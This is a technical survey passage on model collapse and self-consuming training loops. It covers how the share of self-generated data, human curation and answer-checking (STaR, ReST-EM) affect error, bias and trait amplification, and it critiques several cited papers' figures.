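Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive the exact error for a much simpler language model, which estimates the probability of each next token by counting how often it follows a given context. Every round draws n training examples, a fraction s from the latest model and the rest from outside data. The outside examples are new each round, unlike the fixed set in the image experiments.

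Let R₀ be the first model's expected squared error. For large n, the error in round t is approximately

Rₜ = R₀ + s²Rₜ₋₁.

R₀ appears in every round because every round has a finite sample. The other term is error inherited from the last model. If that model was wrong by some amount, a training set with share s of its output is wrong by s times that amount, so the squared error is multiplied by s². Over many rounds the error approaches R₀(1 + s² + s⁴ + …), or R₀/(1 − s²). That is a third more than the first model's error at a 50% share and about five times as much at 90%. At 100% the approximation breaks down, and the exact limit is n times R₀. The curve has no threshold between safe and unsafe shares.

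If every model trains on the same number of examples, no later model can beat the first on average. But if the number of examples grows without limit and the self-generated share stays fixed below 100%, the error goes to zero. The first retraining improves on the original model only if its training set is more than 1/(1 − s²) times as large as the original, where s is the self-generated share. That threshold is about 1.33 times the original size at a 50% share and 5.3 times at 90%.

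The improvement comes from the fresh outside data. Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that if the loop receives no new outside information, for any estimate based on generated data, some estimate based on the original data alone is at least as good. A particular training run can still improve, as the TinyStories models described above did under accumulation, though their first round had left them undertrained.

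A developer might try to lower s by detecting and removing machine-written text. In this model, a detector that guesses at random halves the dataset and leaves s unchanged. A better detector lowers s, but even an ideal one becomes less effective as the model's output becomes more like the outside data, because there are fewer differences to detect.

The accompanying language-model experiment is hard to interpret. Bakshi and Chakraborty trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia film plot summaries, and one of their mixtures of generated and fresh summaries lowered perplexity over the rounds. But they describe the fixed mixture as three quarters fresh in one sentence and one quarter fresh in the next, and they list the decaying-share run both as the only one that improved and among those that did not. The training sets also grew every round, so the experiment would not isolate the effect of the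 share even if the descriptions were consistent.

### When a fixed share stops more data from helping

The counting model makes only random errors. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyses a similar language model and notes the same restriction, that every generator in its framework is unbiased. The results differ when generated data are consistently wrong in one direction.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, build such an error into a linear regression. Real examples follow y = x·w₁ + noise, and synthetic ones follow y = x·w₂ + noise. The quality gap c² is the average squared difference between the predictions from w₁ and w₂. They fit one model to the mixture and test it only on real data.

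If a fraction s of the examples is synthetic, least squares with unlimited data settles on the compromise w₁ + s(w₂ − w₁), whose squared error is s²c². With d coefficients, n examples and noise of variance σ², the total is approximately

σ²d/n + s²c².

Collecting more data at the same synthetic share reduces only the first term. The second term is a floor that disappears only if the quality gap or the synthetic share falls to zero.

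This is the basis for the claim about one example in a thousand, which holds only in the limit of very large datasets. At s = 0.001, the floor is a millionth of c². If σ² equals c², sampling error falls to that level only at a million examples per coefficient. At a 10% share, it reaches the floor at 100 examples per coefficient. One in a thousand is an illustration rather than a measured threshold, because the formula gives every non-zero share a floor.

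The table compares the two kinds of harm at the same share of self-generated data. The middle column uses the counting model, with fresh outside data and a large sample of constant size. The last column uses the regression, with a fixed quality gap.

| Share | Error after many rounds (first model = 1) | Error floor as data grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.000001 | 0.000001c² |
| 10% | 1.01 | 0.01c² |
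| 33% | 1.13 | 0.11c² |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.25c² |
| 90% | 5.26 | 0.81c² |

Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so their main result applies to a single round of training on another model's text as much as to a loop. In a loop, however, the source changes because each new model writes the next batch. They also analyse this case and find that, with enough rounds, the floor disappears and the error approaches σ²d/n divided by 1 − s², the same factor as in the counting model.

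They doubt that the repeated version is practical. It needs real data that grows at least as fast as the synthetic data, and the developer must know which examples are real. In their simulations with half real and half synthetic data, repeated mixing did consistently worse than training on the real half alone.

A loop can converge on the wrong answer. Suppose each generated batch adds the same bias b to the current model's error, perhaps because the developer always samples at a low temperature. If a share s of the training data is self-generated, the error e settles where e = s(e + b), or e = sb/(1 − s). It equals b at a 50% share and 9b at 90%. The loop is stable in both cases, and more data at the same share would not remove the error.

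### Language models and the predicted plateau

To test the theory on text, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, a set of simple stories written by the open model Mixtral. The GPT-2 model then wrote its own versions from the same prompts. The researchers trained new models on mixtures of the two sets, with ten different shares of GPT-2 stories from 0.1% to 100%, and on the original stories alone. They recorded the loss for increasing numbers of tokens.

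Moderate shares slowed the usual improvement from more data, but the curves did not show the predicted plateau. Dohmatob and colleagues expect a plateau, or at least much smaller gains, at larger scales. They attribute its absence here to the good quality of the generated stories, which corresponds to a small c². The experiment supports the view that a fixed share can reduce the gains from more data, but does not confirm that a share of one example in a thousand stops them.

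Their results on model size are mixed as well. Among simplified neural networks trained on 500 examples, the largest performed best when the synthetic examples were few and good, and medium-sized ones performed best when the synthetic examples were poor. Very small networks were never best. The theory predicts that poor synthetic data does more harm as networks grow, until they have about as many adjustable weights as training examples. Beyond that size, larger networks are more robust.

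GPT-2 models with 12, 18 and 24 layers, trained only on generated stories, fit this pattern loosely. The larger models had lower loss when trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, and the smaller ones had lower loss above 30 billion. Whether larger models tolerate more synthetic data therefore depends on how much data they train on.

### A claimed safe zone of 20%

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, come closest to measuring the tolerated share directly. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, had them generate new examples, and fine-tuned the models again on mixtures in which these unfiltered examples made up 0% to 50% of the data. Most runs used the 6.9-billion-parameter model and a single round of retraining.

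That model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 24.1% without generated data, 22.8% at a 20% share, 19.3% at 30% and 14.2% at 50%. Its reading-comprehension score fell less, from 68.2 to 60.3 at a 50% share. Du and colleagues conclude from such results that a share of up to 20% is safe and that degradation speeds up beyond 30%.

The paper's results do not support so firm a rule, because it reports two different accuracies, 19.3% and 23.8%, for the same model, task, round and 30% share. The discrepancy also affects the authors' claim that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, worsens before accuracy does. This early warning appears if the correct figure is 23.8% but not if it is 19.3%.

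The paper's formula for the safe share also does not match the limits it is meant to summarise. It gives about 15% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 16% for the 12-billion-parameter model, but the limits stated in the text are 23% and 27%. A 20% share is more harmful than the summary suggests, since mathematics and code scores had already fallen by 5% and 7% of their starting values.

If the mixtures were all the same size, as the description implies, a 50% self-generated share also halved the number of outside examples. A control trained on the smaller outside set alone would show how much of the loss came from the missing examples. It is also uncertain whether larger models are more robust. At a 30% share, the largest model lost 4.5 percentage points on GSM8K, more than the 3.1 lost by the smallest. The largest model looks more robust only when its loss is measured as a fraction of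 its higher starting score.

Du and colleagues present their safe zone as support for existing methods, including STaR, which they say uses about 15% synthetic data. They do not say which dataset or unit that percentage refers to. They also describe STaR as training a model on its own solutions after checking the answers, which suggests that the synthetic share of the fine-tuning set is far higher than 15%. The figure is not good evidence that STaR works because it keeps synthetic data below a limit. STaR's answer check is also enough to distinguish it from an experiment that admits every output.

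### The same share with and without a restart

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tested how much a restart matters when the share stays the same. They used OPT-125M, the small model from the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. In each round, the current model extended about 1,000 passages of technical documentation, 64 tokens at a time, and the researchers fine-tuned on the generated text. One series used restarts and the other used continuation. Their method can include a fixed proportion of real text while keeping the number of tokens constant, but they set that proportion to zero in the reported runs. The comparison therefore covers only a self-generated share of 100%.

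They measured variety by having the models answer a fixed set of prompts and converting each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Their main score is the logarithm of a determinant, which falls as the answers spread over fewer directions in that space. After 50 rounds, the score had fallen by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 with continuation. Averaged over the 384 directions, this means the spread (in squared units) fell by about a third with restarts and by about 98% with continuation.

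In Gu and colleagues' figures, most of the decline under restarts happened in the first five rounds, after which the score fluctuated without a clear trend, although they describe the decline as gradual. Under continuation, the score stayed close to the restart score for the first six rounds, then fell steeply, recovered most of the way at round 35 and fell again. Because of these swings, the gap between the two scores at the final round is a poor guide to its typical size.

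The gap is also smaller on a simpler measure, the proportion of distinct word pairs in the answers, which fell from 0.73 to 0.33 with restarts and from 0.72 to 0.25 with continuation. Restarting slowed the loss of variety but did not prevent it, even though every round began from weights that the loop had never altered.

### Shares of a stronger model's text

Developers may find a recommended percentage in research on pretraining. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook chapters it had written from scratch. Their main mixtures contained 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic text.

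A mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone at larger data budgets. The best share for rephrased text settled at about 30%. Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text, and textbooks on their own were clearly worse. A model trained on one third textbooks overtook the web-only model after about 20 billion tokens, but one trained on two thirds textbooks stayed behind.

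Mistral-7B, an existing instruction-tuned model, wrote all of this text, so none of it was generated by the models being trained. The rephrased pages also carried information from the human-written originals. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so part of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages, and a developer with well-filtered data would not gain that part. The 30% figure applies to using a capable model's rewrites in one round of pretraining. It does not show how much of its own output a model can tolerate in training.

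The experiment still provides evidence on the returns to more data. Kang and colleagues found no sign of degradation with rephrased text at the scales they considered, while mixtures containing textbook-style synthetic text showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. The kind of synthetic text mattered more than its percentage, as we would expect if the two kinds differed in quality.

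Their findings on model size conflict with those of Du and colleagues. When they extrapolated to larger models at a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens, the mixture with 67% rephrased text became slightly worse than the one with 33%. With larger data budgets, the 67% mixture did slightly better. The two studies may both be right, since one measures the loss of a newly pretrained model and the other measures the task accuracy of a fine-tuned one. Together, they give no general rule for adjusting the share to model size.

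### Why no single percentage follows

Under the regression formula, the same synthetic share can help one developer and harm another. With noise variance σ² = 1 and a quality gap c² = 0.05, a developer with 10 outside examples per coefficient has an error of about 0.1. Adding an equal number of synthetic examples, for a 50% synthetic share, lowers the error to about 0.06, because the larger sample removes more random error than the bias adds. For a developer with 1,000 outside examples per coefficient, moving to the same 50% share raises the error from 0.001 to 0.013. Kazdan and colleagues saw this pattern in the Gemma experiments described above, where generated examples helped only when there were few original ones.

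The acceptable share also depends on how much damage, and what kind, a developer will tolerate. In the counting model, a 50% share eventually raises the error by a third, which might be acceptable in exchange for cheap data in one product but too much in another. The half-and-half face generator produced faces that looked fine but failed on a statistical score.

The share is only one of a loop's settings, so a developer would have to test a particular loop to find its limit. The developer would have to keep the amount of outside data constant, vary the amount of self-generated data, and test over as many rounds as they plan to run. They would also have to use their own selection rule in the tests, since a rule that removes bad outputs changes the quality gap without changing the share.

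## When people choose which outputs are kept

In the loops described so far, errors changed a model's output. When users or developers choose which outputs enter the training set, the output also moves towards what they prefer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, the user asks for a larger version of one, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. If users slightly prefer strong colours, a model trained on JourneyDB will tend to produce stronger colours than Midjourney's average. If that model's users choose in the same way and its developer retrains on their choices, the colours will get stronger again.

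### When the model favours the commonest answer

Some outputs can become more common even if nobody chooses among them. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine photographs of health workers in which doctors and nurses look the same, and two thirds of the human tags are "nurse". A program that always gives the most likely tag will call every new person a nurse, while one that picks tags at random in the learned proportions will keep nurses at two thirds. If users post these tags online and the developer collects them for the next round, the first program's exaggeration enters the training data.

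In their version of the loop, each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with the latest model's labels. The developer keeps all earlier examples and trains a new model on the growing set, so this is accumulation with a steady inflow of outside data. Bias can be any measured rate, such as the fraction of people tagged as nurses. A training method is "consistently calibrated" to within δ if, on average, the model's rate differs from its training set's rate by at most δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's expected rate then never differs from the human rate by more than

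δ(m + k)/m,

provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

The bound matches the formula for a repeated bias in the previous section. Let s = k/(m + k) be the model-labelled share of each addition. If every model exceeds its training set's rate by the full δ, the training set settles at an excess of sδ/(1 − s) over the human rate. The model adds its own δ, which brings the total to the bound, δ/(1 − s). The loop can at most double δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and multiply it by five if the model supplies 80%, but there is no limit if no human labels arrive.

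Taori and Hashimoto tested this first on small images, half of them dogs. They started with 50,000 images and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The fraction of images the model classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset grew tenfold. Another version used subsampled accumulation, training each model on only 50,000 images drawn from the pool. The bias then grew more and came closer to the bound, because later models no longer gained from a larger training set.

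The feedback loop was more harmful on photographs of activities such as cooking. In the categories Taori and Hashimoto tracked, about 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the distortion therefore came from the first model, before any feedback. In categories with a male majority, predictions shifted toward "male".

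Taori and Hashimoto's language experiment compared two ways of generating text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete sentences from the web, restarting from the pretrained weights each round, and the model wrote 80% of the new completions. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable next words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for highly probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The beam search result exceeded the bound they had calculated from the first model's measured error. That error can understate δ, because the definition of δ covers every mixture of labels that the loop might produce.

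Feedback can also make a trait rarer. In the same experiment, 23% of the human text was toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's completions. After 13 rounds, the share of toxic completions was unchanged with nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search.

### How choosing among samples changes the next model

Taori and Hashimoto left human selection for later work. Ferbach and colleagues model it by assuming that a user sees K independent outputs and chooses one with probability proportional to its weight, w(x) = e^r(x), where the reward r(x) is how much the user likes output x. Given two outputs with weights 2 and 1, the user chooses the first with probability 2/3.

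Suppose the current model produces x with probability p(x). The output could appear in any of the K positions, and its chance of being the user's choice depends on the weights of the other K − 1 outputs. If the next model fits the chosen outputs perfectly, its probability of producing x is

p(x) × K × the average of w(x) / [w(x) + w₁ + … + w₍K₋₁₎].

When K is large, the sum in the denominator is close to K times the average weight of the model's outputs, w̄. The two Ks cancel, leaving

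p(x) × w(x)/w̄.

Outputs with above-average weight become more common, and the others become rarer. If the developer trains only on the latest choices, each round applies the weight again, so after t rounds the probability of x is proportional to its original probability times w(x)^t.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that repeated selection has the same mathematical solution as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Selecting outputs for t rounds gives the same result as a penalty of strength 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round. Users who save their favourite outputs can therefore have the same effect as deliberate preference training.

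When the model is trained only on curated outputs, the average weight rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the weights, and it stops rising only when all remaining outputs are equally attractive. The model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs. Their original relative frequencies stay the same because selection does not distinguish between outputs that users like equally. In a real loop, some of these outputs could still disappear by chance because each round uses a finite sample.

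To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten classes, with an image classifier in place of human users. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and the selection rule kept 2,500. When the rule favoured images that the classifier identified as airplanes, the generator produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the rule favoured images that the classifier recognised confidently, whatever their class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal because some classes are easier to recognise. A developer who filters for clear images could therefore unintentionally change what the generated images show.

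### A favoured trait under three data rules

An invented example, not taken from any of these papers, shows how the treatment of old and outside data affects the spread of a trait. Suppose 10% of human-written answers open with a compliment to the user, and the first model reproduces that rate. Users are twice as likely to keep an answer with a compliment as one without. If a fraction x of the model's answers have the trait, the average weight is 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, so the fraction among the kept answers is

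2x/(1 + x).

Selection doubles the odds that an answer opens with a compliment. Under replacement, the odds rise from 1:9 (10% of answers) to 16:9 (64%) after four rounds. Under accumulation, each round adds an equal-sized batch of kept answers to the pool but no new human text. In fixed-share mixing, 10% of the new human answers in every round open with a compliment.

| Rule | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
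|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 18% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Accumulation, no new human data | 14% | 23% | 35% | 100% |
| Fixed mixing, 20% self-generated | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Fixed mixing, 50% self-generated | 14% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| Fixed mixing, 80% self-generated | 17% | 42% | 64% | 65% |

Keeping earlier data slows the trait's spread but does not stop it, and the earlier bound on random errors does not apply. The trait passes 50% after 27 rounds but takes more than a thousand to reach 90%.

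After four rounds, the accumulated set is 80% self-generated, the same share as in the last row, but the trait is only about half as common. The accumulated set still contains batches that went through one or two rounds of selection, while all the self-generated data in the fixed mixture comes from the latest model.

A constant inflow of outside data puts a cap on the trait. If self-generated answers make up a fraction s of each training set, the trait settles where

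x = 0.1(1 − s) + s × 2x/(1 + x).

Solving this equation gives a trait level of about 12% when the self-generated share is 20%, and 65% when it is 80%. If a developer keeps all old data and adds new human and self-generated data in constant proportions, the trait reaches the same level more slowly. The level is the same because the trait's rate in the pool stops changing only when each addition contains the trait at that rate. In this model, keeping old data delays the trait's spread, and adding outside data limits how far it spreads.

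The jump between the 20% and 80% shares is easier to understand for a trait that never occurs in the human data. While the trait is rare, selection doubles its frequency, and mixing in human data multiplies it by s, the self-generated share. The trait dies out if s is at most one half. Above that, selection sustains it, and at an 80% share its frequency settles at 60%. More generally, if users are w times as likely to keep answers with the trait, it persists only when s exceeds 1/w. At a 20% share, w would have to be greater than five.

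These results depend on perfect fitting, a constant preference and human data that contain no model text. If people copy the model's compliments into their own writing, the 10% in the outside data rises, and so does the cap. In the extreme case where outside text always matches the current model, mixing it in only slows the spread.

The example also treats each answer as kept or rejected on its own. If users instead choose between two answers, most pairs at the start contain no compliment, so the choice cannot favor one. With the same weights, the trait would rise under replacement from 10% to 13% in one round and to 27% in four. A product that shows two options would therefore amplify this preference more slowly than one where users save answers individually.

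### How far outside data protect a loop

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of the cap. If users choose among K outputs and the self-generated share s is below 1/K, no output becomes more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as common as in the outside data. With four options and a 20% share, the limit is four times the outside frequency. This limit is for the worst case over all possible preferences, so a mild preference like the one in the example stays far below it.

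In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) reach the same 1/K threshold for users whose tastes differ. They prove that below this threshold, the loop converges to a single outcome and small changes in preference have only small effects. With no outside data, a tiny change in preference can decide the whole outcome. For example, two equally popular styles would keep their proportions indefinitely, but if one became slightly more popular, it would eventually displace the other. This can happen even when users disagree, because the loop responds to their average preference.

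Loops with a larger self-generated share can also be stable. In one CIFAR-10 run, Ferbach and colleagues used one third filtered self-generated images and two thirds real ones. The average reward, which the filter selected for, rose and then levelled off, while the classes stayed roughly equal in size.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users whose tastes move each round towards the average output they see, instead of assuming constant preferences. They trained an image generator for 20 rounds on selected outputs alone, with simulated users who at first preferred airplanes. Airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95%. When the users at first preferred cats instead, the generator moved towards cats. When 90% of each training set came from the original photographs, each of the ten classes stayed near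 10% in both cases.

The experiment is weak evidence about changing tastes because the simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, and at most 18% over the whole run. The accompanying theorem does not explain the stable result. With the experiment's settings, it guarantees a single outcome only if the self-generated share is below about one in ten billion, whereas Wei and colleagues used 10%.

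Their more useful result is that less outside data was needed when more of it came from the unfavoured classes. They wanted each of four such classes to make up at least 8% of the output. When half the training set was drawn evenly from the original photographs, all four fell short, at 6% to 8%. A set with only one third outside data met the target when the researchers chose more of the outside images from those classes. At the collection costs they assumed, this was about a third cheaper than meeting the target with an evenly balanced set that was 80% outside data. Developers could use this approach to protect traits they know selection suppresses, but not traits nobody thought to monitor.

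Outside data may also fail to protect a model against deliberate manipulation. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image generator remained vulnerable to malicious selection when the researchers added only a limited amount of real data.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on each other's outputs. Increasing the share of human-selected data for one model can make it match its own users' preferences less well, because the change also alters the other model, whose outputs the first model trains on. In the theory, more selection always helps a single model that trains on its own selected output.

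### Tests with language models

Language models can become more biased even when users don't choose which outputs are kept. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures how evenly models predict the occupations of men and women from short biographies. The gap between the sexes stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points when models were repeatedly trained on human-written text, but it generally grew when they were trained on model-written text, reaching 14 to 20 points depending on the method. The increase came before any significant fall in general knowledge scores, so a developer tracking only those scores would have missed it.

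Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that many other traits do not grow in this way. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models traits such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or a mystical tone, then repeatedly fine-tuned the models on their own output. Each round restarted from the initial model and replaced the earlier data with new output, without selecting among outputs. Another language model scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

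The traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents showed amplification. Some chat runs also showed it, but the effect was fragile. One model became more superstitious when its trait came from 24 examples, but lost the trait almost entirely with 26. Stronger traits tended to make the text less coherent, and one model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis. These results fit the reweighting formula, which predicts no change when every output has the same weight. Imperfect copying can explain the fading.

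Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning that trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. In the main experiment, they treated the latest model's answer as preferred and the initial model's answer as rejected, to imitate users who consistently like the newest model. In a variant, they took the rejected answers from a more recent model. When each round continued from the previous weights, traits grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. The answers often remained fairly coherent, although sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared.

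The formula of Ferbach and colleagues cannot explain this difference, because it assumes that the model fits its data perfectly, and such a model ends up the same wherever training starts. In the preference-tuning runs, the starting weights also served as the reference for a penalty on change. When each round continued from the previous model, the penalty did not count drift from earlier rounds, whereas restarting from the initial model kept the reference fixed. Roe and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many rounds of preference tuning build on one another. Their evidence comes from small datasets, single-turn questions and an artificial preference for the newest model, and they did not test whether adding outside data would also have limited the growth.

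## Self-training on checked answers: STaR and its successors

If a developer keeps only correct answers, the selection formula from the previous section still applies, with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model solves a mathematics problem in a fifth of its attempts, a next model that fitted the correct attempts perfectly would solve that problem every time. Real models fit imperfectly and must also solve new problems, so actual gains are much smaller. But the formula shows how a loop can discard each round's text and still improve, because the developer keeps the list of problems and answers and uses it to check the next round's text.

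In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) compared self-training with and without a filter, which the replacement experiments described earlier did not do. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on its own solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Each round continued from the previous weights and used only the newest solutions. Without a filter, accuracy on test problems fell from 21.9% to 15.3%. When they kept only solutions with the right final answer, it rose to 37.1%. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accuracy fell from 27.4% to 19.4% without the filter and rose to 32.0% with it. Both versions discarded earlier solutions, so replacement alone does not make accuracy fall.

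### STaR

Many later loops build on the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, designed to teach a model to reason in writing before it answers. Few datasets contained written reasoning, and paying people to write it was expensive. Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and with problems whose answers they knew. Each round has five steps:

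1. Show the model a few problems with worked reasoning, then have it write reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. Keep the reasoning that leads to the known answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. If the new reasoning reaches the answer, keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
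4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept in this round.
5. Have the resulting model write the next round's reasoning. Stop when accuracy levels off.

The hints let the model learn from problems it fails. Without them, it would eventually stop solving new ones. Returning to the original weights in step 4 is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on others.

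The first task was adding two numbers of up to five digits. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with hints raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%. A GPT-J model fine-tuned on 10,000 sums without any reasoning reached 76.3%. When Zelikman and colleagues left out the hints, the model generally had to master one length before it improved on the next.

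They also tested the loop on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. STaR's score may be slightly high, because Zelikman and colleagues reported their best result on the development set. On GSM8K, the loop ran for 36 rounds without hints and another 10 with them, but the final model was trained on only 28.7% of the training problems, with hints supplying just 0.5%.

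The check covers only the final answer, not the reasoning, which is a serious weakness on multiple-choice questions. With five options, a random guess passes a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that at higher sampling temperatures, more attempts reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps eventually became meaningless.

### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a simpler loop on larger models and harder problems in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). Their method, ReST-EM, is named after an earlier method (ReST) and the statistical procedure expectation-maximisation. It alternates between collecting good outputs from a fixed model and training a new model on them. They used PaLM 2 models, 7,500 training problems from MATH (a set of advanced mathematics problems) and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS.

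In each round, Singh and colleagues had the current model write 32 solutions to every MATH problem or 64 to every APPS problem. They kept solutions that reached the known answer or passed the tests, using at most 10 per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. Then they fine-tuned the original PaLM 2 on these solutions and had the new model write the next batch.

On MATH, most of the larger model's improvement came in the first round. Its accuracy was 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round made the models worse on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming test. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising with every round, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. APPS had less than a third as many training problems as MATH, and neither loop received new ones.

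They also tested continuing training from the previous round's weights instead of restarting. This did about as well on APPS but substantially worse on HumanEval. Restarting therefore protected abilities outside the training task, although it did not prevent the second-round decline.

Singh and colleagues' findings on how to obtain more correct solutions conflict with those from STaR. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and improved their models, whereas Zelikman and colleagues found that temperature harmful. Singh and colleagues also stopped using hints because, in preliminary tests, hints led to many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Their model, PaLM 2, was far more capable than the GPT-J model used in STaR, which could explain why its varied attempts were more often sound.

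### Solutions written by people

Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also beat fine-tuning on human-written ones. Part of that advantage came from quantity, because the datasets usually had one human solution per problem and the model could supply several. To remove that difference, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and used one model solution or one human solution for each. The model's solutions still gave better results. The researchers suggest this is because a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would already write.

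Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, found the same with an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. It answered 52.5% of test questions correctly after training on 2,000 of its own GSM8K solutions, and 45.5% after training on 2,000 written by people. Amin and colleagues, however, found almost no difference on GSM8K when they started from the pretrained version of that model. It scored 37.1% after five rounds of filtered self-training and 36.9% after one round on human solutions. A model that has already learned one style of answering may lose more by imitating another, but neither experiment tested this.

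### What comes from outside

| Setting | STaR | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated share | All solutions used as training targets | All solutions used as training targets |
| Earlier data | Discards old solutions, keeps problems and answers | Discards old solutions, keeps problems and answers or tests |
| Curation | Correct final answer, with a second attempt using a hint | Correct final answer or passing code, at most 10 solutions per problem |
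| Starting weights | Original GPT-J every round | Original PaLM 2 every round |
| New outside data | None, except that each arithmetic round draws 10,000 problems from a fixed pool of 50,000 | None |

Apart from a few worked examples in the prompts, the model wrote all the reasoning it learned to reproduce, so the self-generated share is close to 100%. But both loops depend heavily on outside data. Every round starts from the same problems, answers and original weights, and people supplied the problems, the answers and most of the text used to train those weights. On MATH, checking also adds 7,500 × 32 = 240,000 verdicts a round. Each verdict shows whether a solution reached the right answer, which the model did not reliably know.

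The results do not show that an imperfect check would be enough. If a test suite accepts some broken programs, the same faults enter the training data in every round and would become more common in the model's output.

### How much outside correction is enough

A model trained only on its own filtered answers cannot learn from a problem it never solves. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model hints. Amin and colleagues studied a more general remedy, in which an outside source, such as a person, supplies answers to the failed problems, many of which may be wrong.

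In their algorithm, the current model makes k attempts at every problem, and the developer keeps one correct attempt if there is any. The outside source, called a weak labeler, answers all the remaining problems. At least a fraction β of its answers must be correct, but the developer doesn't need to know which ones. The developer adds both kinds of answers to all the earlier data, giving the labeler's answers a total weight of α in each round, and trains the next model on the combined data.

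The guarantee concerns the share of the given problems that the final model answers correctly. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, this share is at least 1 − ε if the number of rounds T and the number of attempts k satisfy

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

k ≥ (2 ln T + ln N)/β,

where N is the number of problems. Take 7,000 problems, a target of 95% correct and α = ε = 0.05. If a tenth of the labeler's answers are right, the formulas require 58 rounds with 170 attempts per problem. If half are right, 13 rounds with 28 attempts are enough.

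The argument is that one lucky correct answer leads to many. Once the labeler has answered a problem correctly, the next model gives that answer some probability. With enough attempts, the model will probably produce the answer again, and the answer will pass the check and enter the data with full weight. Correct answers then outweigh the old wrong ones. Each round, the labeler solves at least a fraction β of the remaining problems, so at β = 0.1, at most about 35% of the original failures remain after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty.

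The theorem requires some correct outside answers but sets no minimum for their weight. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the idealised assumption that the model exactly reproduces the proportions of answers in its training data for every problem, however little weight the problem has. They expect a realistic model to need α to stay above some minimum. The theorem also assumes that the check makes no errors, and its guarantee covers only the training problems.

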